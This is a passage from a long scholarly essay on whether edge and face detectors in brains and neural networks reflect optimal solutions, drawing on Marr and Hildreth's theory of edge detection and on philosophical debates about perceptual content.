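One of those algorithms grew out of Barlow and a colleague's question about why we have edge detectors at all. Barlow's answer was that edges are suspicious coincidences, in which many pixels change together far more often than they would by chance. A brain whose learning pushed its units' activities toward statistical independence might therefore end up with edge detectors. *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) tested this idea with a method called independent component analysis.

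Independence is a much stronger requirement than lack of correlation. Suppose two units have uncorrelated outputs *u* and *v*, with zero mean and equal variance. Then *u* + *v* and *u* − *v* are also uncorrelated, because the average of their product is the average of *u*² minus the average of *v*², which is zero. So requiring the outputs to be uncorrelated doesn't distinguish between the two pairs. Now suppose that *u* and *v* are independent, and that each is usually 0 but occasionally 1 or −1. Then *u* − *v* is usually 0, but it is always 1 or −1 when *u* + *v* is 1. The sum and difference are therefore not independent, so requiring independence rules them out and leaves the original pair.

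Bell and Sejnowski trained their network on 17,595 patches from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Their conference paper, *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, reports that 106 of the 144 learned filters were tilted, 37 were small checkerboards and one measured overall brightness. When they ran the method on Olshausen's images, it produced patterns much like those from sparse coding.

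The goals of sparseness and independence overlap heavily, at least for natural images, so these two results are not separate pieces of evidence. Olshausen and Field also wanted independent activities and chose sparseness as a way to get them, while the filters that Bell and Sejnowski trained for independence turned out to have unusually sparse outputs.

Image classification is a more distant goal, since it rewards a network only for naming what is in a photograph. Yet the first layers of classifiers typically contain edge filters too, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton noted in their review. Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network to judge curvature from shading, and it also developed units like bar and edge detectors.

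Finding tilted filters in the cortex is therefore only weak evidence for one of these goals over another. If such filters had a 90 per cent chance of appearing under sparse coding and a 90 per cent chance under classification, finding them would not change the odds between the two. It would count against a goal that rarely produces them, such as the one behind principal components analysis. Finer details might help distinguish the goals, but they are hard to interpret. Bell and Sejnowski's filters at first covered a narrower range of scales than Olshausen and Field's patterns, partly because the two pairs had processed the photographs differently beforehand.

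A match is also weak evidence of how the brain reaches the solution. Bell and Sejnowski's learning rule changes each connection using information from elsewhere in the network's connections that may not be available to a real synapse. In Marr's terms, they could be right about the computational theory but wrong about the algorithm.

### Why have a separate system for faces?

Researchers can also train networks on different tasks and see which task reproduces the organisation of a brain region. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues did this for the regions that respond mainly to faces. They trained some networks to recognise objects, some to recognise faces, and some to do both. Networks trained on only one task did poorly on the other, while those trained on both developed separate systems for faces and objects.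 According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages of processing remained general and the final stages relied on components dedicated to faces.

Nancy Kanwisher, a member of the team, stresses that they built nothing specific to faces into the network. She concludes that the brain has a separate system for faces "because that is what an optimized solution looks like". The networks trained on one task support this argument, because if one trained on objects had recognised faces well, there would have been little reason to expect a separate system to help. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of separation doesn't require an inborn face mechanism. Brains may still have one, since evolution could have produced the same separation in a different way.

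*Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach from the system's layout to its quirks. People are unusually bad at recognising upside-down faces. Networks trained to recognise faces had the same weakness, but networks trained on objects did not. A network trained to tell cars apart did worse on upside-down cars. The weakness therefore seems to come from learning fine distinctions among things that are usually upright, and needn't involve anything special about faces.

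Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, used the same strategy to study why people see faces in objects such as electrical sockets. They trained networks on combinations of four tasks (identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects), then compared the networks with human judgements and magnetic recordings of brain activity. Networks whose training included categorising objects responded to the illusory faces more as people do. This fits their hypothesis that the illusion results from optimising one visual system for both faces and objects.

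These studies all need an untrained network as a control, which is easy to forget. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, randomly shuffled AlexNet's weights and showed it faces and 15 other classes of image. Some units still responded selectively to faces. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes similar findings by other researchers, who found units selective for the number of items in a picture both in networks trained only on objects and in untrained networks. A preference for faces is therefore not enough to show that any learning goal produced it.

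Training does affect larger patterns. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* reports that a network's architecture alone gave it some similarity to the human brain, but its layers lined up in order with the stages of human vision only after training to categorise real objects. Comparing trained and untrained networks shows which resemblances are due to the training goal.

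Even a property that appears only after training may not be what the training was for. *Challenging the Classical View* found that networks trained to label the identity of a face also came to represent its expression, and that networks trained to label expressions also came to represent identity. Someone who found both kinds of information in a brain region could therefore infer either goal.

In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, models learned only to predict how particular regions of the human brain respond to images. The model of the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, identified faces better than the models of other regions and better than a network trained on a task instead of brain responses. This supports the usual view that the region helps to identify faces, although later stages of processing in the brain may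 not use the information.

### Measuring how close a mechanism is to the best

"It looks like a good solution" is a vague claim, and no real cell matches an ideal filter exactly. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, developed a way to measure the match. They begin with a utility *U*(*θ*), a number for how well a system with settings *θ* would serve the proposed goal. They then suppose that real systems have settings with probability

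*P*(*θ* | *β*) = exp[*βU*(*θ*)] / *Z*(*β*),

where *Z*(*β*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If *β* is 0, every setting is equally likely and the goal is irrelevant. As *β* grows, the probability concentrates on the best settings. Suppose there are just three possible settings, with utilities 0, 1 and 2. At *β* = 0 each has a probability of one third, but at *β* = 3 the best has a probability of about 0.95. One neuron with the best setting is therefore only about 2.9 times as likely at *β* = 3 as at *β* = 0. Ten such neurons, recorded independently, would be about 35,000 times as likely.

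Recordings are noisy, so Młynarski and colleagues combine these probabilities with the probability that each setting would have produced the recorded data. They can then test whether *β* is above zero and estimate how large it is.

They tried the method on 250 receptive fields from the primary visual cortex of macaques, using the sparseness of a filter's responses to natural images as the utility. They generated a million random filters as a chance baseline, and 204 of the 250 cells scored higher than 95 per cent of them. On a scale where 0 is the average for random filters and 1 is the best possible score, the cells as a whole reached 0.69. One group of 135 cells reached 0.94, another group of 95 reached 0.52, and the other 20 did no better than chance.

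The result shows that most of these cells respond much more sparsely than a random filter would. It doesn't show that sparseness is their function, because small, tilted filters that arose from some other goal would probably pass the same test. Młynarski and colleagues present it as a demonstration of the method and note that cells that look poor individually may still belong to an efficient population.

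Their analysis of 117 cells from the rat retina is more informative because it compares two goals. One was predictive coding, in which a cell signals how far the present light level departs from what the recent past would predict. The other was conveying the present light level as fully as possible. The cells reached 0.85 for predictive coding. For conveying the present level, the estimate of *β* was negative, so the cells tended away from the settings that would have served that goal well.

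### The charge of storytelling

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of explaining every trait of an organism as the best solution to some problem. They compared such traits to the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that support a dome. Putting a dome on round arches always creates these spaces, but in St Mark's in Venice mosaics fill them so neatly that a visitor might suppose the spaces exist for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divide an animal into traits, imagine a use for each, and imagine another if the first fails. They said biologists accept these explanations because they are plausible and rarely consider that a trait may be a by-product.

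Optimality theories of vision are open to this charge. The face-selective units in a shuffled network could easily be by-products, like the spaces under the dome. The theories are also adjustable. Młynarski and colleagues observe that theorists often tune a constraint by hand until the predicted solution looks like the data, and that a more flexible utility makes it easier to call a system optimal. Their own work has some of this flexibility. They suggest that the less sparse cells in the visual cortex may face unknown constraints or serve a different goal. That is reasonable, but Gould and Lewontin would expect a defender of sparse coding to say the same thing.

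The usual reply is that investigators can test rival goals by comparing predictions that were not used to formulate those goals. The results from retinal cells could have supported either goal, and they clearly supported one. The experiment with upside-down cars was a new test of whether the weakness with inverted faces comes from a task's demands. After estimating *β* for the visual cortex, Młynarski and colleagues predicted, with no free parameters left, how sparseness would vary from cell to cell, and the prediction was close to what they observed.

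Comparing candidate goals answers the complaint that optimality theories cannot fail. It is less effective against the complaint about by-products, because it only finds the best of the goals tested. The comparison must also include models with no goal, such as untrained networks or random filters, and these may be poor stand-ins for what development would produce by itself.

Some researchers go further and try to infer the goal from the activity. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* considers a network whose units are each either silent or firing, and describes a possible goal by assigning a reward to each state of the network. The method looks for rewards that would make the observed activity a good strategy. Młynarski and colleagues point out that their own method would do something similar if it allowed any utility and assumed that the system is optimal. An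 investigator who makes that assumption can learn which goal fits best, but cannot also test whether the system is optimal for any goal.

### When the history survives

We know the training goal of an artificial network because an engineer wrote down the loss, but the goal of the whole network doesn't settle the function of a part. Méloux and colleagues knew that their small network computed XOR, and still found many incompatible interpretations of its units. Since we know that InceptionV1 learned to classify photographs, we can infer that a curve unit probably helped with that, but not how.

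The training record can supply part of what is missing. Engineers often save checkpoints, copies of the weights at different stages of training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value as a network learns, and can easily repeat the experiment. Evolution leaves almost no comparable record. Fossils don't preserve the wiring of a frog's ancestors, and nobody can rerun the frog's evolution without flies.

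Simon and colleagues think that nothing about the learning process is hidden, but that its complexity makes a theory hard to develop. They see one emerging from several lines of work, including simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly and simple laws that hold across many real networks. They call this theory learning mechanics and hope it will relate to interpretability research as physics relates to biology. Because it mainly describes coarse statistics of learning, it may explain why certain kinds of networks tend to develop certain features without identifying what a particular unit is for.

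The useful evidence about a particular unit is the record of what pushed its weights up or down. The loss is an average over training images, so its derivative is too, and an investigator can split that derivative by type of image. Suppose that at an early checkpoint, images with clear outlines contribute −0.6 to the derivative for one of a filter's connections, images of fur contribute −0.1, and images of shadows contribute +0.3. The total is −0.4, so gradient descent strengthens the connection, mainly because of the outlines and despite the shadows. At a later checkpoint, another unit may have taken over the outlines, so that their contribution is 0, while fur contributes −0.2 and weight decay offsets it, leaving the connection unchanged. The connection formed because it helped with outlines but persists because it helps with fur, so the answer to "what is it for?" depends on whether the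 question is about its origin or its persistence.

A record like this could also help explain the curve units' preference for lines that stick out like the teeth of a comb. If the preference appeared along with the response to curves, and no type of image strengthened it separately, it would look like a by-product. If photographs of wheels or fur strengthened it later, it would look more like something training favoured for its own sake.

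Splitting the derivative by image still cannot separate the effect of a dog's outline from that of its fur when both are in the same photograph. To do that, the investigator would have to train two copies of the network from an early checkpoint, one on the original photographs and one on versions with the fur smoothed away. If the filter develops the same way in both, the fur was not necessary for its development.

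## Is an edge in the image, in the world or in the theorist's description?

A filter receives only brightness values, but a person who sorts training images into outlines, fur and shadows already knows what the images show. Marr and Hildreth took this difference seriously in their 1980 theory of edge detection. They started from changes in brightness and had to justify using the word "edge".

### Finding where brightness changes

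Brightness changes at many scales in an ordinary image. It may change from one pixel to the next in the weave of a jacket, and over fifty pixels at the soft border of a shadow. Marr and Hildreth concluded that no single filter could detect all these changes well, so they blurred the image by several amounts and looked for changes in each copy separately.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. A crude version for a single row gives the pixel a weight of ½ and each neighbour a weight of ¼. The fine stripes 10, 14, 10, 14, 10, 14 then become an even 12, 12, 12, 12, while a large step from dark to light survives as a gentler one. Marr and Hildreth use weights that follow a bell curve, the Gaussian:

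*G*(*r*) = (1/2π*σ*²) exp(−*r*²/2*σ*²).

Here *r* is the distance from the central pixel, and *σ* sets how far the blur reaches. Marr and Hildreth wanted each blurred copy to keep only a limited range of scales. They also wanted the blur to draw only on nearby points, because creases, scratches, shadows and other causes of brightness changes in a scene have definite locations. These aims conflict, and the Gaussian is the best possible compromise between them. When Marr and Hildreth tried a filter that limited the scales strictly but drew on distant points, strong changes in the image produced echoes that corresponded to nothing in the scene.

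The next step is to find the changes. Take a slightly blurred step from dark to light:

10, 10, 10, 30, 50, 50, 50.

The two-pixel filter (right minus left) gives 0, 0, 20, 20, 0, 0, which peaks in the middle. Applying it again to those results gives the second differences, one for each of the five inner pixels:

0, 20, 0, −20, 0.

A zero-crossing is a place where the output changes sign. This row has one, at the fourth pixel, whose brightness of 30 is halfway between dark and light. The zeros at either end of the list don't count, because the output doesn't change sign there.

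In a two-dimensional image, a filter that takes second differences only from left to right would miss a perfectly horizontal boundary. Marr and Hildreth could have used several filters for different directions, but it is cheaper to use the Laplacian, written ∇², which adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions and treats every orientation alike. Its drawback is that the zero-crossing can shift to one side if brightness varies unevenly along the boundary. Blurring an image and then taking the Laplacian has the same effect as applying one combined filter:

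∇²*G*(*r*) = −(1/π*σ*⁴)(1 − *r*²/2*σ*²) exp(−*r*²/2*σ*²).

The weights are negative in a central disc and positive in a ring around it. If *σ* is one pixel, the weight is about −0.32 at the centre, zero at a distance of 1.4 pixels and about +0.04 at two pixels. The negative and positive weights cancel, so an evenly lit patch gives zero.

Many cells in the retina have receptive fields of roughly this shape. Light at the centre excites some of them and inhibits others. Marr and Hildreth proposed that these cells supply the filter's output, and that some simple cells in the visual cortex detect the zero-crossings. At a boundary, cells of one type fire just on the bright side and cells of the other type fire just on the dark side. A cortical cell that fired only when both were active would mark the zero-crossing between them, and taking its inputs from two parallel columns would give it a preferred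 orientation. Such a cell would not be linear, so their objection that a linear cell cannot signal a bar would not apply to it. But it would still mark a feature of the filtered image, and that feature need not be the border of an object.

### One row, four scenes

In each of the following four scenes, light and reflectance give the left side a brightness of 10 and the right side 50. If the middle pixel lies half on each side, all four scenes produce the row 10, 10, 10, 30, 50, 50, 50.

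| What changes | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| Paint on a flat board | Reflects 10 per cent of a light of strength 100 | Reflects 50 per cent of the same light |
| A shadow on an evenly painted wall | Reflects 50 per cent of a light of strength 20 | Reflects 50 per cent of a light of strength 100 |
| A fold in a sheet of matte card | Turned about 78 degrees away from the lamp, so it catches a fifth of the light | Faces the lamp |
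| A gap in depth between a box and a wall of the same colour | The wall, about 2.2 times as far from a small lamp, so it catches a fifth of the light | The box |

The numbers are identical for all four scenes, so a filter of any size gives the same output for each. An object ends at the zero-crossing only in the last scene.

In *Vision*, Marr (1982) explains that he had deliberately avoided the word "edge" up to that point because it suggests a real physical boundary, and he had described only zero-crossings, the places where the output of some filters passes through zero. "We have no right to call these edges," he writes, unless we can say what gives us the right. For Marr, the heart of visual perception is the inference from the structure of an image to the structure of the world. Calling zero-crossings edges from the start would assume that inference instead of explaining it.

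### How the theory earns the word "edge"

There is a physical reason, but no purely mathematical one, for the zero-crossings in a coarse copy of an image to line up with those in a fine copy. Marr and Hildreth attribute changes in image brightness to changes in illumination, in a surface's reflectance, and in the surface's orientation or distance from the viewer. Each of these happens at a particular place, so if a small filter finds a zero-crossing there, larger filters should normally find one in the same place.

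They then reason from the image back to the world. Under their spatial coincidence assumption, zero-crossings that have the same position and orientation in filters of several neighbouring sizes are caused by a single physical phenomenon. Where filters of at least two well-separated sizes agree, the theory records an edge, along with its position, orientation, contrast, length and width. Edges, bars, blobs and the ends of lines make up what Marr calls the raw primal sketch, which he describes as the first representation whose elements are likely to reflect physical reality directly.

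The reversal is where the assumption can fail. A single cause usually produces aligned zero-crossings, but aligned zero-crossings don't have to come from a single cause. Marr's own test case is a shadow that falls on a change in reflectance. Suppose a paint that reflects 25 per cent of the light meets one that reflects 50 per cent, and a soft shadow covers the darker paint and fades out gradually across the paler one. The row might be

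10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 24, 28, 32, 36, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40.

Ordinary second differences change sign between the sixth and seventh pixels, where the paints meet. A crude larger filter compares each pixel with the pixels four places away on either side, rather than with its immediate neighbours. Its output changes sign between the eighth and ninth pixels, because the fading shadow shifts the sign change to the right. This difference in position is evidence that there are two causes.

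Now suppose the shadow has a sharp border exactly where the paints meet. On the left, the paint reflects 20 per cent of a light of strength 50. On the right, the paint reflects 50 per cent of a light of strength 100. The result is again 10, 10, 10, 30, 50, 50, 50. The zero-crossings line up at every size, so the theory implies one cause where there are two. Marr concedes that the locations of the zero-crossings may not be enough to separate the causes here, but expects such cases to be rare.

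He is probably right about shadows that happen to fall across paint. But colour, depth and lighting often all change along the border of an ordinary object. The assumption holds there only if the border counts as one phenomenon, and the filters cannot establish that it does.

Some evidence suggests that human vision combines scales in a similar way. Marr discusses a portrait of Abraham Lincoln that L. D. Harmon made out of coarse squares. People have to squint or defocus the picture to see the face, even though larger filters produce a rough version of the face. According to Marr, the borders of the squares account for the larger filters' output, so the visual system records nothing further. Harmon and Bela Julesz reported in 1973 that when they removed the middle spatial frequencies, people saw Lincoln behind a visible grid. The fine and coarse zero-crossings no longer matched, and Marr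 infers that the visual system attributed them to different things. If so, the rule produced a mistake, because the picture contained no grid in front of a face.

Even when the spatial coincidence assumption is correct, it doesn't identify which physical phenomenon caused the edge. "Edge" in the raw primal sketch covers the borders of paint, shadows, folds and objects. The philosopher Frances Egan notes in her encyclopedia entry *Vision* that it is too early at this stage to treat every sharp change in brightness as an edge in the world. In Marr's theory, separate processes later estimate depth from the differences between the two eyes' images, from motion and from shading. The box in front of the wall would produce a difference between the two eyes' images that the painted board would not.

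### Cracks, shadows and content

Philosophers soon used Marr's theory as a test case for what determines the content of a perceptual state. Tyler Burge argued in 1986 that the viewer's surroundings help determine it. His general thesis, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* calls anti-individualism, is that the nature of most mental representations depends partly on things outside the individual's body.

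In *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, Farkas retells one of Burge's thought experiments, about a viewer named Sebastian. Small shadows normally cause a certain state in Sebastian's visual system. One day a crack of the right size causes the same state, and he mistakes the crack for a shadow. In another possible world, the laws of optics are different and cracks normally cause this state. Burge holds that when a physically identical Sebastian looks at a crack in that world, his state represents a crack and he is right about what he sees. Since the two Sebastians are the same inside, what their states represent cannot depend only on what is inside them.

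Burge took Marr's theory to support this conclusion. As Egan (1991) reconstructs the argument in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, Marr's theory describes visual states by what they represent, and identifies what they represent by their normal causes. Those causes could have been different while everything inside the viewer stayed the same, and the theory would then have assigned different contents to the same internal states. Marr and Hildreth's rule for combining filters gives the argument some support, because the rule makes sense only given how shadows, surfaces and paint behave. *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument from Success* agrees that Burge captures an important aspect of the theory, but calls his account misleadingly incomplete.

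If Burge is right, a label can be false even when it fits every fact about the viewer's brain. "Crack detector" would be false of Sebastian but true of his double. An investigator could not discover this difference just by recording from the two brains or intervening in them, and would have to find out what normally causes the state in each world.

Gabriel Segal replied in 1989 that the state has the same content in both worlds, and that this content is broad enough to cover both cracks and shadows. Farkas describes this as the natural way to resist Burge's conclusion. Segal argued that what one stage of vision represents is tightly constrained by what the next stage uses. If the next stage processes thin dark marks in the same way whatever caused them, nothing in the system limits the state's content to shadows. The label "shadow detector" would then be false in both worlds because it is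 too narrow, and Sebastian's early visual system would not misrepresent the crack. To check a label, an investigator would have to trace how later stages use the state's output.

Broad contents are hard to falsify. If a hair on the wall also causes the state, someone could add hairs to the list of things the content covers, and then pencil lines, until the state could never be wrong. Altschul (2015) argues that if anti-individualism is true, a perceptual state cannot have a content that rules out error. This helps Burge's theory allow for mistakes, but it won't persuade Segal, who rejects anti-individualism. A better defence for Segal is that later use limits the content. If the next stage uses the signal to locate dark marks on surfaces, then a signal caused by pressure on the eyeball is false, however many kinds of mark the content covers.

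Egan objects to Segal's proposal for a different reason. A content that covered every possible normal cause would be a long, miscellaneous list, and it is hard to see how that list would explain later processing any better than a plain property of the image, such as a thin dark line.

### "Edge" as a gloss

Burge and Segal both assume that Marr's theory gives its states contents, but Egan rejects this. According to *Content, Computation and Externalism*, most philosophers agree with her that content doesn't determine which computation a system performs, although they disagree about what role content plays.

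Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, borrows an example from Martin Davies. In the example, a component of the visual system works out the depth of surfaces from the differences between the two eyes' images. A physically identical component in some creature's auditory system works out a property of sounds. Swapping the two would change neither the creatures' behaviour nor their internal processing. Egan concludes that the two components carry out the same computation, so neither depth nor sound can be part of what defines that computation.

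Marr's text gives this reading some support. Egan points out that Marr accepts ∇²*G* as an adequate information-processing description of what the retina does. She also notes that the processes grouping edges and bars into larger units work on their position, length, width and orientation. Those processes would group the border of a shadow the same way as the border of a box. Egan grants that the raw primal sketch is the earliest stage we could sensibly interpret in terms of things in the world, and it is also where Marr is first willing to use the word "edge".

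Other parts of the text are harder for Egan to explain. Marr justifies the spatial coincidence assumption by what causes brightness to change, and if we left out paint, shadows and surfaces, the rule for combining filters would look arbitrary. Egan answers that facts about the world can explain why a computation is useful without being what its states represent. Her answer is coherent, but it makes the theory of vision depend on more than the formula.

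Egan's 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* explicitly includes those facts in its account of representation. Egan's *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarizes the view in three claims. First, calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about. Second, a state doesn't have its content essentially, since the same kind of state could have had different content or none. Third, people attribute content for practical purposes.

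On this view, a complete explanation of an ability such as seeing in depth covers all three of Marr's levels, with the top one stated as a mathematical function. It also has an ecological component, Egan's term for general facts about the animal's normal surroundings, including which things in them reliably go with which internal states. If objects usually end where zero-crossings line up, a system that finds aligned zero-crossings will help an animal find objects. This explains the animal's success without having to say that a state means "edge".

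Egan calls "edge" a gloss, an informal characterisation that connects the mathematics to our original question of how an animal sees its surroundings. The gloss also lets us sort the system's responses into correct ones and mistakes, but Egan holds that a state is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss that someone has chosen for a purpose. Similarly, in a reply to a reader of her summary, she says a theorist may interpret a frog's signal as "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether they want to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival or the workings of its prey-catching mechanism.

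Egan regards the internal states, the computations and the correlations as real, so her view is not that talk of representation is make-believe. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of the book, Orlandi (2026) explains Egan's comparison with measurement. When we say an object is at 20°C, we use a number to pick out a real physical property, but we don't suppose that the object contains or refers to the number 20.

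Egan's account deals well with the four scenes because it can explain why no experiment seems able to settle what the filter's output means. Two investigators could agree about everything the filter does, how often each kind of scene produces a given row, and how later stages use the result, and still disagree about whether the output means "brightness changes here" or "something ends here".

If Egan is right, whether the label "edge detector" can be false depends on what someone uses it to claim. The claim that the system computes ∇²*G* is false if the outputs don't match the formula. The claim that its zero-crossings usually coincide with the borders of objects is false in a room full of hard shadows. Only the further claim that the output means "edge" cannot be false, because it is a gloss, which can be unhelpful or misleading but does not state a fact about content. For example, Sebastian's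 state is mistaken relative to the gloss "shadow" and correct relative to "thin dark line". On Egan's view, an experimenter can therefore still test much of what they would want to test in a label, provided they spell out the claim.

### Same arithmetic, different content

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's conditions for content to play a real role in explanation and argues that some research meets them. The conditions are that scientists use the content to tell internal states apart, and that something other than the scientists' convenience determines what the content is.

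Heemskerk's case study is a 2017 experiment by Le Chang and Doris Tsao on face cells in macaques. They marked landmarks, such as points along the hairline, on photographs of 200 faces. They then derived 25 numbers that describe a face's shape, meaning the arrangement of its landmarks. Another 25 describe aspects of its appearance that are independent of shape, such as skin texture and colour. They modelled each cell's response as a weighted sum of the 50 numbers. Cells in one part of the face system were mainly sensitive to shape, and cells in another part mainly to appearance.

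Suppose, to simplify, that a face has just two scores, 3 for shape and 1 for appearance. A shape cell with weights of 2 and 0 gives 6, and an appearance cell with weights of 0 and 2 gives 2. Both cells multiply the scores by their weights and add the results, so Heemskerk argues that the mathematics doesn't distinguish them. Chang and Tsao distinguish them by what they encode. The weights differ, but Heemskerk argues that no mathematical principle sets them. They come from how each cell responds to particular aspects of real faces, and on this view they would explain nothing about recognising faces without that connection.

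Egan has a fairly good answer. Doubling the first number and doubling the second are different functions of the same pair of numbers. The ecological component can include the fact that the first number measures the arrangement of landmarks, along with other facts about what the cells respond to. The case does show that arithmetic alone cannot explain face recognition, but Egan doesn't claim that it can.

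Heemskerk's stronger point is that a signal correlates with too many things for correlation to determine its content. Faces tend to appear with hands, for example, but hands play no part in recognising faces. Heemskerk therefore limits the content to properties that the system can detect and that later stages can recover from the signal. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, but the neurons that receive its output treat any rate above 50 as 50. An experimenter could read the colour from the neuron's activity, but the rest of the brain could not. This limit comes from the system, not from anyone's choice of description. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct a face from about 200 cells, and they propose that the brain reads the cells in a similar way. Heemskerk acknowledges that this needs further testing, so it is still uncertain whether the cells meet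 the requirement.

Heemskerk's standard rejects some familiar labels. Chang and Tsao never define "face" precisely, so Heemskerk treats the claim that their cells represent faces as a gloss, but counts "shape", in their technical sense, as part of the theory. For Marr and Hildreth's filter, the standard would allow "brightness changes here, at this scale" if later stages can recover that information. It would reject "an object ends here", because the filter cannot distinguish an object's border from a shadow's. That label would be false even if nearly every zero-crossing happened to lie on an object's border, though Egan could then accept it as a convenient gloss.

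### Can anyone find the mechanism without the label?

In separating mechanism from gloss, Egan assumes that investigators can identify the mechanism without relying on content. Mace and Roskies doubt this in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. A vehicle is the physical state or signal that has a content, as ink on paper has a meaning. Nobody knows in advance which signals in a brain are the vehicles. Experimenters vary something, such as a feature of a stimulus, look for activity that changes with it, and provisionally suppose that the activity represents it. Further results may lead them to change what they count as the signal, for example from a cell's firing rate to the timing of its spikes, or from one cell to a whole population.

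Mace and Roskies conclude that the label must be part of the theory because it is so important for identifying the mechanism. They expect that Egan will have to accept either that vehicles also depend on the investigator's purposes or realism about both vehicles and content. When a reader raised a similar objection about the choice of which correlations matter, Egan replied that scientists do describe the ability they want to explain in terms of what an animal sees or knows, but that their explanation need not use those terms.

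Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might describe some piece of brain tissue in purely causal language. This weakens their case, because an idea can be essential to finding a mechanism without being part of the description of how it works. But they identify a practical problem that Egan's distinction doesn't remove. Even in an artificial network, where we can inspect every weight, someone has to decide which combination of units counts as one signal. The car signal in InceptionV1 is spread over units that mostly respond to dogs, and a researcher with no interest in cars might never have picked it out.

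If they are right, a false label can do more harm than a misleading description, because it can lead the investigator to the wrong signal. It is also harder to refute, because when a prediction fails, the investigator can revise either the label or the signal, and the failure alone doesn't show which was wrong.

### Uncertain content is not missing content

Orlandi disputes Egan's reasons for thinking that content is only a gloss, one of which is that we cannot settle whether the visual system represents edges or discontinuities in the light. But being unable to say exactly what a state represents doesn't show that it represents nothing, or that our interests decide what it represents. Some attributions are better than others because of how the mechanism works, which system it belongs to and what environment it operates in. On this view, it can be false that a unit represents a clock even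 if nobody can settle whether it represents an edge or a discontinuity in the light.

Orlandi also argues that Egan begs the question when she claims that the same kind of state could have had a different content. If a visual state is the kind of state it is partly because it represents something visible, then the identical component in an auditory system is in a different kind of state. Orlandi compares the component to an aneroid barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where.

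The objection shows that the swapped components don't prove Egan's conclusion, since someone who already counts content as essential will describe the swap differently. But the barometer doesn't establish the opposite conclusion either. Its inner workings are the same in both uses, and it becomes an altimeter because people install it in an aircraft and read heights from it. Orlandi appeals to what states "are designed to represent" within their system, but nobody installs the filters in a visual cortex, so their design would have to come from evolution or learning. This kind of realism therefore needs a theory of how history gives a part its function, and such theories disagree about which effects count.

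## Did perception shape the concepts used to explain it?

Burge, Egan and Orlandi disagree about what a visual state represents, but all three describe the scene in front of the viewer in terms of edges, shadows and surfaces. These terms may reflect how human vision divides up a scene. If they do, an investigator who uses them and then finds that the visual system picks out the same things may have learned less than it seems.

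The worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. We have the concepts of edge, surface and object partly because we see as we do.
2. We use those concepts to describe the world that people and animals see.
3. We then explain seeing as the detection of the things we have described.
4. So our explanation assumes part of what we wanted to explain.

The modest reading of the conclusion is that a match between the edges in a scene and the "edge cells" in a brain is weak evidence, because both descriptions depend on the same human way of seeing. The bold reading is that edges exist only for creatures that see as we do. The premises give some support to the modest reading but don't establish the bold one. Similarly, people first learned about heat through their skin, but that doesn't make heat a product of skin.

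### Does vision supply the concepts?

The first premise is plausible. Weiskopf's *Observational concepts* describes concepts that become available to someone simply because they are in a certain perceptual state. Vision delivers a scene already divided into objects, each with a location, colour and texture, and the concept then attaches to an object that vision is tracking. If this is right, the division into objects comes before the words for them.

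Gauker (2017), in *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as*, denies that perceptions contain concepts. Someone looking at a wooden Windsor chair might be seeing it as a chair, an armchair or a piece of furniture, and Gauker finds no reason to pick one of these as the content of the perception. More specific contents raise the same problem. Suppose someone cuts a blue slab in half, moves the top half forward and shaves its sides. From one angle the two pieces look exactly like the whole slab, so nothing in the experience determines whether it represents one facing surface or two.

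This doesn't refute the first premise, because Gauker accepts that vision sorts a scene into objects and surfaces without using concepts. It is a bigger problem for the third premise. If the experience doesn't determine whether there is one surface or two, the description "it detects a surface" may be more definite than anything in the perception.

### Inscription errors

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith called this kind of mistake an inscription error in his 1996 book *On the Origin of Objects*. A theorist writes assumptions about what exists onto a system or its task, then reads them back off the system "as if that constituted an independent empirical discovery". Corazzon reprints the passage in *Brian Cantwell Smith On the Origins of Objects*.

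Ross (2023), in *A flexible, sloppy blob*, uses face recognition as an example. One system might build its own category of face out of patterns of colour, contrast and shadow. In another, constraints in the program might impose the category. People would say that both systems respond to faces, but in the second case only the user has a concept of a face.

The concept of an edge can mislead in the same way. If engineers train a network on image patches that people have labelled "edge" or "no edge", finding a unit that tracks the difference does not show that vision is built from edges. The tilted filters that Olshausen and Field's program learned from natural photographs are better evidence, because the program had no such labels and people supplied only the name.

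Smith thought the problem went deeper than careless labelling. In an exchange published in 2002, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that a theory of representation could assume the things that science assumes, such as particles, tables and mountains. Smith called this "viciously circular", because whether something counts as an object depends partly on somebody treating it as one. He owned an ancient redwood with clumps of shoots, some 50 feet high, around its base, and asked how many trees that made. He thought science does not settle the question and has no need to. Smith therefore accepted the first two premises and concluded that the third explains nothing.

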